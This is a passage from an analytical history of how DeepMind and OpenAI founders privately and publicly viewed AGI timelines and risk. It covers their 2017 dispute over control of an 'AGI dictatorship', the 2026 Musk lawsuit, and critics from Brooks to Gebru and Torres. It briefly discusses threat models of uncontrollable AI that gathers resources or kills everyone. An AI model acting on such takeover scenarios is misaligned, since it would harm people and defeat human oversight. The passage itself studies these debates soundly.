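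Musk didn't define a "deep mind", but he presumably meant something like AGI. If so, he thought there was a serious chance that DeepMind would build it by early 2019. He may have inflated the number on purpose, since he was trying to give his colleagues a sense of urgency and wrote in the same email that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

Sutskever disagreed that morning, telling Musk that solving concepts would not be enough. Researchers also had to work out unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using what a system learns on one task to do another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn after training). AI was also "doing pretty badly with language". He wrote that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". Computers might be too slow as well, but "we can't tell". He thought large clusters of computers mattered less than good people.

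That same month, Hassabis told his Oxford audience that human-level AI was decades away and would need further advances. Sutskever gave Musk no number of years, but he also thought that several important ideas were missing. He had no public to reassure, and he was writing to a colleague who wanted to hear that AGI was close. His reply suggests that a well-informed researcher could sincerely doubt in early 2016 that AGI was near, so others who expressed such doubts publicly may have been sincere too.

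Seventeen months later Sutskever was much more confident. In a memo to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, he argued that the simple early ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed faster computers. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training took longer, researchers lost track of what they were doing, and if it took less time, they built a bigger model. He concluded that the speed of the hardware determines which breakthroughs are possible.

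Sutskever expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it at least 10,000 times faster. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He allowed two to four more years of experiments to find that algorithm. On this schedule, AGI could arrive between about 2023 and 2025.

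He still listed missing ideas, such as how to make a system curious or teach it to discover causes. But he now expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, and he compared this to physicists working out the universe with a big enough particle accelerator. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because an accelerator gives physicists new data but they still have to think of the theory.

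Sutskever was also asking for money. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he told Musk, OpenAI's main funder, that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Some of his shorter-term forecasts were far too optimistic. He predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and there would be convincing chatbots. Robotics was still far from solved in July 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years after that. He also promised that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Researchers were still working on that problem years later.

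The memo still shows that OpenAI's research director had adopted AGI within a decade as a working assumption. In January 2018, reporting on talks with possible donors and investors, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI could happen in ten years or less. In its launch post, OpenAI had told the public that the date was hard to predict. The two claims are compatible, because something can be possible within ten years and still hard to date, but OpenAI gave possible donors and investors a more definite picture than it had given the public.

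### The "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI could not buy that much hardware with donations alone. In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be right any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Later that month Musk sent them a news article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and then become a "Government project (when: ??)". He seems to have expected a government to take over at some point, which OpenAI had not told the public.

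To form a for-profit company, the founders had to decide how much of it each would control. According to Field, Sutskever and Brockman proposed giving Musk 51.20 per cent of the shares and themselves and Altman 11.01 per cent each, with the rest for employees.

Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, talked to Brockman and Sutskever that August and sent Musk their concerns. They would accept Musk having a lot of control if he gave the company a lot of time. But they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and that power would be spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company. That same month, according to Field, he told his money manager to keep withholding his usual $5 million quarterly donation.

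The talks resumed, and in September Sutskever suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one each for the other founders. Musk wanted four seats for himself and three for the others combined. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members, or to 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Four seats on a board of 16 would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

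Another of Musk's rules made this promise less reassuring. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a newcomer. By voting together, Musk's appointees could stop the board from growing beyond seven members and so keep their majority. Musk may not have intended this. He told the others that board votes were almost never close and that he had been impressed by the discussions.

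A week later, on 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would keep his power as the company approached AGI, even if he didn't currently intend to.

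Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once a company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual" and would continue without them if they resigned.

They then compared Musk with Hassabis. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they wrote, and said they were too. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose, especially when other structures were available. This is a good argument even if Musk's intentions were benevolent, because it depends on how much power he could take, whatever he said he wanted.

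Their message to Altman was shorter and more personal. They wrote that they hadn't been able to trust his judgment fully because "we don't understand your cost function". A cost function is what a machine-learning system tries to minimize, so they meant that they didn't know what Altman wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI connected to his political goals. But they praised him for resisting Musk on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the issue.

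They also criticised themselves. Almost two years after announcing that they wanted a good outcome for everyone, the two wrote that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years influence their decisions, and that they "have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

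According to Big Technology, Brockman also wondered in his journal whether OpenAI really wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". On the other hand, he noted that Musk was famous and smart and had "the resources". The entry is good evidence that Brockman meant what he told Musk about dictatorship, because he was not trying to persuade anyone in a journal. The email alone would be weaker evidence, since he sent it during a negotiation, when the charge would have been useful against a partner who wanted most of the shares.

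Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Without one, he wrote, he would be "a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In the published exchange, he did not answer the questions about his motives. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found some of their messages childish and wanted ten days away to think.

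The founders gave much less evidence against Hassabis than against Musk. Hassabis did hope for a single AGI project, and Musk had called DeepMind's approach "one-ring-to-rule-them-all" in 2015, but a single project need not be a dictatorship. In June 2017, Hassabis and his co-founders told their staff about a plan for a board on which DeepMind would hold three of nine seats, while Musk wanted four of seven at OpenAI. OpenAI's founders may not have known about DeepMind's plan, which was private.

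The founders' circle continued to regard Hassabis as a threat. In February 2018, Field reports, Zilis urged Musk to find a way to slow him down, saying there was "a very low probability of a good future" otherwise. Musk doubted he could. That summer Zilis passed on a rumour that some DeepMind employees met without their phones because they thought Hassabis might be spying on them. This was only gossip about a competitor, which she had heard from Altman and another friend.

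### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

The for-profit plan collapsed after the September email, and the founders still needed money, so they considered selling a new digital currency. On 21 January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the sale and its possible unintended effects. Ten days later Musk rejected the sale because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He also wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

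Brockman replied that night with a plan for OpenAI to design its own AI hardware, build a massive data centre and grow from 100 employees at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and listed what it would have to do to keep it. One item was to put more effort into "the safety/control problem", instead of the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. He added that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

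Brockman also wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan meaning that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI should lose the race rather than "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", because a rival in charge of AGI was a lesser danger than an AGI that killed everyone.

Brockman made the point while explaining how to protect OpenAI's reputation, and he called the moral high ground a tool. But his argument makes sense only if he thought AI might kill everyone, and it was awkward to make to Musk, who had just complained that OpenAI was losing, so it was probably more than public relations. Brockman was also remarkably optimistic, writing that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

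Musk didn't respond to the point in the published exchange. Five hours later he forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a message from Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI for Tesla. Karpathy thought OpenAI could compete with Google only by attaching itself to Tesla. Musk agreed, and resigned from OpenAI's board that month.

In April 2018 the founders wrote the "better red than dead" idea into the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This answered a question Altman had left open in May 2015 about what a second laboratory should do if it fell behind. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Brockman and Sutskever had called Hassabis a possible dictator seven months earlier, so DeepMind, the rival most likely to finish first, might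 not have qualified.

### Which fear the founders wrote about more

The founders worried from the beginning that the wrong people would control AI. Altman's first email was about beating Google, and the launch drafts were about preventing a few people from holding all the power. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Control was also the main subject of the 2017 dispute.

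They seldom wrote about AI that nobody could control. Among the emails published by the first week of the trial, only two from this period describe that danger plainly. Sutskever wrote about unsafe AI and a hard takeoff in January 2016, in reply to Hassabis's warning, and Brockman wrote the other email in January 2018. Altman's proposals for a Safety Board and a consent rule could apply to either danger, as could Musk's 2015 remark that AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat.

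In a June 2017 technical update, Sutskever praised self-play, a method in which AI systems improve by competing against one another. He wrote that the answer to such a contest was to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". This is close to the process that Good and Bostrom feared, but Sutskever presented it only as a promising route to AGI. His memo the next month listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": better results, more processors, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage.

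The founders wrote about ownership because they were negotiating over a company, which doesn't show that they cared little about losing control of AI. OpenAI employed safety researchers, whose ordinary work had no reason to come up in a dispute about the company's structure. Some of the arguments also took place in person, and safety mattered enough to the staff for an intern to confront Musk, the company's main funder, about it. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* reports that Musk responded by calling the intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" at a company meeting. Dario Amodei, then leading OpenAI's safety team, helped to give Achiam a trophy in the shape of a golden donkey's backside.

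The two fears also rest on different assumptions, since anyone who worries about an AGI dictator assumes that the dictator could make the AGI obey. Alexander had mocked that assumption in December 2015, in an essay that Sutskever knew. If the main danger is Hassabis or Musk ruling the world, OpenAI should hurry to build AGI first, but hurrying makes things worse if the main danger is an AGI that no one can control. Between 2015 and 2017 the founders mostly behaved as though a dictator were the greater danger.

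### The trial and the choice of evidence

Both sides in Musk's lawsuit chose which of these emails the public would see. In 2024, OpenAI published a selection on its website that included Musk's demand for initial control of the company. It also included Brockman's January 2018 email with the line about everyone dying, an email that makes OpenAI look like a responsible company. The "Honest Thoughts" email came out through the court case and was useful to both sides because it criticised both Musk and Altman. OpenAI also blacked out names. In its version of a December 2018 email, Musk complains that humanity's future is in the hands of someone whose name is missing. The trial exhibit shows that he meant Hassabis.

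The emails are also incomplete because the founders sometimes chose to talk instead. They had often written about fundraising and hardware, but in December 2018 Altman told Musk he would rather not email his latest thoughts on either. They may have kept other sensitive matters, such as their real forecasts, out of their emails too.

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity by turning it into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. In February 2023, Altman had texted Musk that his public attacks hurt, and Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026). Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, the same year, so his alarm about OpenAI was by then also good for his business. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge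 & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and he didn't file until 2024. He argued that he didn't understand what OpenAI was doing until 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it.

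The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that under the verdict form, they were to skip that question if they found that the claims were brought too late. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* can give a different impression, because it says the jury rejected Musk's claims that OpenAI's leaders betrayed its founding principles.

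Musk said he would appeal. Other parts of the case were still open, including his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, so he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq, as of 10 August 2026 she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) covers an appeal in a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, and a settlement could mean that no court ever rules on whether OpenAI's founders kept their promises.

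## How did critics read the leaders' positions?

Between 2014 and 2017, the best-known critics of talk about AI risk were other AI researchers, who thought the danger was too remote to worry about. Critics later became more suspicious of the leaders themselves, especially after the founders' emails began to appear in 2024. They asked why the leaders had built a technology they thought might kill everyone, what they gained by talking about the danger, and which harms that talk had hidden.

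### Too much credit for a speculative danger

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company made the Roomba vacuum, told people to relax. Less than three weeks after Musk likened developing AI to summoning a demon, Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

Brooks thought people had mistaken progress on one skill for progress towards a mind. A deep learning program could pick out pictures of cats, but it didn't know what a cat was, or that cats have more in common with dogs than with salamanders. It also had no goals of its own. The Roomba could avoid stairs and circle a dirty patch until it was clean, but it treated a person like any other obstacle. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. He didn't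 expect faster computers to solve these problems. Aircraft had existed for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and they needed new mathematics as well as more computing power. A machine that could deliberately harm humanity would have to understand the world, handle objects better than people do and outwit them, and he thought each of these was much harder than the landing.

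Brooks's essay is more convincing about timing than about danger. Showing that nobody can build an evil machine doesn't rule out the danger, because Bostrom's paperclip machine harms people without malice. That machine would still have to outwit people, and Brooks was right that no machine in 2014 came close. But he also cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which counts against his own guess that it would take centuries. Chatbots can now explain how a cat differs from a salamander, although people still argue about whether they understand the difference.

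Brooks complained about prominent people "who are in tech but not AI", which described Musk but not Legg or Hassabis. A columnist at Fortune (2015) responded more directly to OpenAI's founders three days after the launch, saying that intelligent machines were not frightening because studying history had shown that people eventually harness technology. But every machine in history has been less intelligent than its makers, so history is a poor guide to what a superintelligent one would do.

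Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was a closer rival. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook, in a post he marked as not really serious, that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and at least a few decades away. He thought it would take a series of stupid mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quoted and answered the post.

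In City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, LeCun said the will to dominate was a human trait, and that machines would be violent or jealous only if someone explicitly made them so. If one did become dangerous, he said, people could build a second AI to destroy it. Given equal computing power, the second would win because destroying the first would be its only job, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.

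But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting to dominate. LeCun's second AI would also have to be ready in time and follow its instructions, as would the many AIs that Altman was counting on. The car comparison is stronger, since engineers do fit brakes. But it assumes that engineers have time to make the technology safe, and at Asilomar Hassabis described a race in which they might not have enough time.

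LeCun and Hassabis thought the danger was about equally far off, but Hassabis concluded that people should start preparing, while LeCun concluded that there was little to prepare for. LeCun has since become harsher. In *Yann LeCun*, a Time interview from after ChatGPT's release, he called existential fears about AI "preposterous" and compared the people who hold them to an apocalyptic cult.

In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Oren Etzioni blamed the alarming headlines on Musk, Hawking and above all Bostrom. He tried to settle the question by asking fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, and 80 of them, or 41 per cent, replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it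 in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never happen.

These figures don't support the headline. Etzioni asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and three-quarters of them thought it would arrive eventually. An answer of "more than 25 years" could mean 2045 or 2500. Most of the answers were also consistent with what Hassabis was telling the public.

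Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a researcher associated with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that Bostrom's book was influential because of the clarity of its explanation, not its forecasts, and that Etzioni had not addressed this. They also criticised the design of his survey and found its results similar to those of Bostrom's own poll. According to the institute, Etzioni responded constructively and apologised, and the editors added his apology to the article.

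Lists of experts can't settle the matter either. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander listed prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity, to counter a list of sceptics by the writer Ramez Naam. He argued that the two camps disagreed less than the lists would suggest. But most of the field probably agreed with the sceptics. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who later became one of the fiercest critics of the AGI laboratories, recalled that many of her colleagues laughed at Musk.

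### Knowing the danger and building anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the leaders had not taken the danger seriously enough. In remarks that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, he called OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything" about the risk. He thought its founders worried about secret elites getting AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. In his view, the openness and speed they offered made that problem worse.

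Yudkowsky presents this as his reaction in 2015, but he also mentions ChatGPT, so he was speaking at least seven years later. The argument doesn't depend on hindsight, because Alexander made much the same case against OpenAI within a week of its launch. Yudkowsky also says OpenAI came out of a conference on AI disaster, presumably the one in Puerto Rico. The conference may have influenced Musk, but the idea of a laboratory first appears in the published emails more than four months later, in Altman's message of May 2015.

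In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On this view, it makes little difference that Hassabis wanted an ethics board or that OpenAI was a non-profit, because good intentions would matter only if they led the two companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

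Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get started, though. He introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). This doesn't make his later argument wrong, but it shows how easily someone who feared superintelligence could end up helping people who wanted to build it, when almost nobody else was interested in the subject.

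Some reviewers of Mallaby's biography have since made a similar charge against Hassabis. In a 2026 review for the Indian news site The Wire, Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain wrote that Hassabis "knows the peril" and "built the machine anyway". They begin with the book's story of Geoffrey Hinton telling Bostrom at the Royal Society that he expected people to use AI as a weapon against ordinary people. When Bostrom asked why he was building it, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

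Critics have less evidence for Hassabis's motives than for Hinton's. They quote him saying that, at his desk at two in the morning, he feels reality "screaming at me" to be understood. This shows that he is intensely curious, but not that he considered the danger and decided to ignore it. His 2012 lunch with Musk is better evidence that he knew of the danger, and he spent years afterwards trying to bring DeepMind under outside oversight. The Wire's reviewers give him credit for some of this and describe a series of failed attempts to govern AI. By their account, he now hopes only to be present when people make the important decisions.

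Altman had answered the charge before anyone made it, in the email where he proposed building AI before Google did. Musk held a similar view in public. According to a Vanity Fair profile excerpted in *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (pbokelly, 2017), he thought it better to reach very advanced AI first and share it than to let technology companies or governments hide it.

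This defence consists of two claims: that somebody will build AGI whatever the founders do, and that it helps to have careful people among the builders. The first claim was plausible by 2015, when Google, Facebook and Baidu were all hiring AI researchers. The journalist Karen Hao disputes that claim in *Empire of AI* (2025), her critical history of OpenAI. Wink quotes her as writing that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable." A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley could have raised more than $1 billion without a clear purpose.

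Hao's own reporting on DeepSeek complicates this. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says the Chinese company matched American models with about a hundredth of the computing power by combining published techniques. If so, people outside Silicon Valley could have built comparable models with far less computing power. But DeepSeek did it after OpenAI had shown that large language models were worth building, and it might not have tried otherwise. So AGI may have been coming anyway, but probably on a different schedule.

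OpenAI's founding is a harder test for the second claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that Musk, Altman and Sutskever "torpedoed" the plan for a single project when they launched OpenAI, because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power. Windows Central reports that he cited the emails in support. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later and didn't witness its founding, but the emails do support his account of the distrust.

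The two laboratories were competing from the start. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message in which Altman passed on a secondhand report that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". If it was true, DeepMind was less relaxed about its new rival than Mallaby suggests. Seven years later, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Hassabis to talk of wartime. OpenAI's founders had meant to make AI safer by adding a careful laboratory, but they gave DeepMind, whose leaders also worried about the danger, a strong reason to hurry.

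OpenAI's founders could answer that Google owned DeepMind and resisted every serious attempt by DeepMind's founders to bring in outsiders. Anyone who doubted in 2015 that Hassabis could control what Google did with his work turned out to be right. But this is a better reason to distrust Google than to start a second laboratory, and OpenAI's founders seem to have put little effort into the alternative Altman had proposed that spring, asking governments to regulate everyone.

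People who shared Yudkowsky's fears did not all agree about this. The foundation Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Shivon Zilis, quoted in Transformer, Altman said Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't committed to anything. Karnofsky evidently thought that someone worried about AI could do more good inside OpenAI than outside it, as long as it stayed a non-profit.

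### A mission that helped to recruit

Hao gives a less flattering explanation of why OpenAI's founders talked about saving humanity. She spent three days inside the company in 2019 and published the first magazine profile of it in 2020, before the emails came out. She wrote that the company praised openness but kept secrets, praised collaboration but competed hard, and denied having commercial motives after taking $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years.

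In her interview with Democracy Now!, Hao describes the mission as the solution to a business problem. When Altman wanted to start a laboratory, Google already employed many of the best researchers. He couldn't outspend Google and was too late to be first, so he needed something else to attract talent and public goodwill, and he chose a non-profit with an inspiring purpose. Hao supports this with a saying Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, that the most successful people build religions. Altman added that the best way to do this seemed to be to build a company.

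The blog post is weak evidence because Altman wrote it two years before OpenAI existed, and it was about successful people in general. The emails are much stronger evidence. Sutskever wrote that sharing research was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. These emails strongly support Hao's claim that the founders knew their mission was useful.

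Hao's argument is less convincing about the warnings of danger. If the founders had used fear of extinction to sell the project, they would not have left it out of OpenAI's launch announcement. They recruited people by promising that AI would benefit everyone and that nobody would have to worry about profit. Altman had also published his bluntest warnings before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, although he may already have had something like it in mind. The mission wording Hao quotes, about AGI benefiting all of humanity, comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, not its launch.

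Musk was probably the least calculating of the leaders. Hao (2025), in *Book excerpt*, describes him meeting publishers in New York because he wanted to write a book about threats of extinction, including AI. He was already rich and famous, and a book about extinction would not have helped him sell cars. His warnings later helped OpenAI attract money and attention, but there is little sign that he began making them for that purpose.

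In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao said it was "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes in AGI's dangers and promises or just finds those beliefs politically useful. She divides believers into "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Her more important claim is that both groups conclude they should control AGI themselves because they think it is coming soon. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, she says that OpenAI put speed before everything else, including safety, once it treated AGI as a contest with a single winner.

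This describes well how OpenAI's founders argued in 2017, when nearly everyone wanted to stop somebody else from controlling AGI. But it doesn't fit all doomers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst outcome of anyone Hao describes, and they want nobody to build AGI. Brockman, who thought "better red than dead," was at least willing to lose. The doomers' beliefs make it easy to justify racing, but someone who takes the danger seriously enough can draw the opposite conclusion from them.

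### Present harms and a shared ideology

Some time after Musk's MIT talk, Gebru, then a young researcher, asked him at a Stanford event why he was so obsessed with AI when climate change was more clearly an existential threat. Hao reports that Musk replied, "Climate change is bad, but it's not going to kill everyone," and said that AI could. Suleyman, then at Google, made a similar complaint to Gebru's in 2015 when he called existential risk a distraction from other problems.

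Gebru later developed her objection into a theory with Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they criticise. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Transhumanists think people should use technology to enhance themselves radically and perhaps become something beyond human. Longtermists think the enormous number of possible future people should weigh heavily in decisions now, as in Bostrom's calculation about future lives.

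Gebru and Torres published the theory in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace transhumanism to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the push for AGI grew out of this tradition and kept its discriminatory attitudes, including its fixation on measuring intelligence. They see the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction as closely related, because both assume that a godlike machine is possible and matters more than anything else.

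Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can build an AGI safely. People can test a machine built for a definite purpose because they know what it should and shouldn't do, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do anything. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems with a clear, limited purpose instead. They add that calling AGI a safety problem lets a company present itself as humanity's protector while it makes unsafe products and gathers power. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, describes this on its page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

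In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres explicitly applies the theory to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the history supports this. For example, Legg received a prize from the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky helped Hassabis. Altman's post about merging with machines is plainly transhumanist.

But the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Bostrom's argument about machines that gather resources could be correct even if everyone who first believed it had objectionable politics. Gebru and Torres also concede that some people who work on AGI don't share these ideologies, and Suleyman talked in 2015 about hunger and inequality. The paper's strongest argument is the one about testing, because it doesn't depend on where anyone's beliefs came from. Amodei and colleagues had described a related difficulty, using a cleaning robot as an example.

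At Truthdig's event, Gebru recalled that when she first heard the case for AI risk, someone told her that even a minuscule chance of extinction would outweigh everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, and many philosophers would agree. But the laboratories' leaders weren't relying on minuscule chances. Legg's guess of 5 or 50 per cent would justify alarm even if one cared only about people alive today. The dispute is then about whether such guesses are worth anything, which is the question Brooks raised.

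Hao's reporting bears on whether attention to long-term risk made present harms worse. Her most telling case involves the training method that Christiano, Legg and their colleagues developed in 2017 as a step towards safer AI. Companies went on to employ tens of thousands of people to rate chatbots' answers. Hao told Scientific American about a woman called Winnie who did such work through the platform Remotasks. Winnie never knew who she was working for, waited months for tasks, and then worked 22 hours straight to earn enough to feed her children. Hao also met workers in Kenya whom OpenAI had contracted to help build a filter for toxic text, a job that required them to read some of the worst material on the internet.

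The researchers could hardly have foreseen in 2017 how companies would later buy human feedback, and a company could use the same method while paying people properly. Still, work meant to prevent a future disaster became part of a harmful industry, and its safety benefits do not help Winnie. Her case is weaker evidence of what the leaders thought between 2014 and 2017, when DeepMind and OpenAI had few products and hardly any workers like her.

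### Which of these can be true together

Brooks and Yudkowsky can't both be right about the danger if Brooks meant that superintelligence is centuries away. If the danger is real and near, the leaders gave it too little weight, not too much. Hao's view is closer to Brooks's. She told Scientific American that she doesn't believe AI will develop agency of its own, so it is natural for her to ask what else the leaders gained by warning about the danger.

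Gebru and Torres also reject the prospect of a machine god, but they disagree with the most cynical version of Hao's account. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes Torres as saying that building AGI was "initially about utopia rather than profit", and that profit became important later. If so, the founders believed in their mission from the beginning, and that belief was itself the problem. This is compatible with Hao's description of a quasi-religious movement, because leaders' belief in a mission can help it attract followers and money.

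Yudkowsky could accept nearly everything Hao says about recruitment, since people can profit from a real danger. He has much less in common with Torres, who wrote in Truthdig in October 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares were hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern for safety. Yet the two sides want some of the same things in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, and Gebru and Torres want researchers to build limited-purpose systems instead of pursuing AGI.

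Hao's favourite example of such a system is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. The Wire's reviewers also admire AlphaFold, but they accuse Hassabis of knowingly building a dangerous machine and share some of Gebru's concerns. They complain that Mallaby only briefly mentions the writers and artists whose work trained the models, and barely mentions the human reviewers who shape how the models behave. They also think his admiration for Hassabis sometimes turns into advocacy, and that he treats Altman and Suleyman less fairly.

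## Why did the leaders speak so cautiously?

Perhaps the leaders thought AGI was far off. They may also have feared ridicule from other researchers, needed to keep a parent company, donors and recruits happy, or expected public alarm to bring bad regulation and speed up rivals. Any of these reasons could have led a founder to tell a reporter in 2015 that the danger was decades away, so we can't tell from his public words which one he had. But what he said in private, and what later made him more open, would depend on the reason. The leaders' later accounts of their earlier views help, although people who succeed at something improbable often remember having expected it.

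### Whether they believed their own forecasts

If Hassabis believed his public forecast, he would have given the same one in private and moved its date earlier as AI improved. His known warnings to Musk contain no date, and his later accounts conflict.

By 2024 Hassabis was describing DeepMind as a 20-year project, begun in 2010, that was on schedule. He avoided giving the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a firm date that year, but he implied that AGI-like systems were on track for 2030, according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. In another interview, Harry Stebbings asked Hassabis whether a good chance of AGI within five years was sooner than he had once expected. "Not really," Hassabis said, and recalled that when they were starting the company, Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. If Hassabis remembers correctly, he had a date around 2030 in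 mind while he was telling audiences that AGI was "many decades" away.

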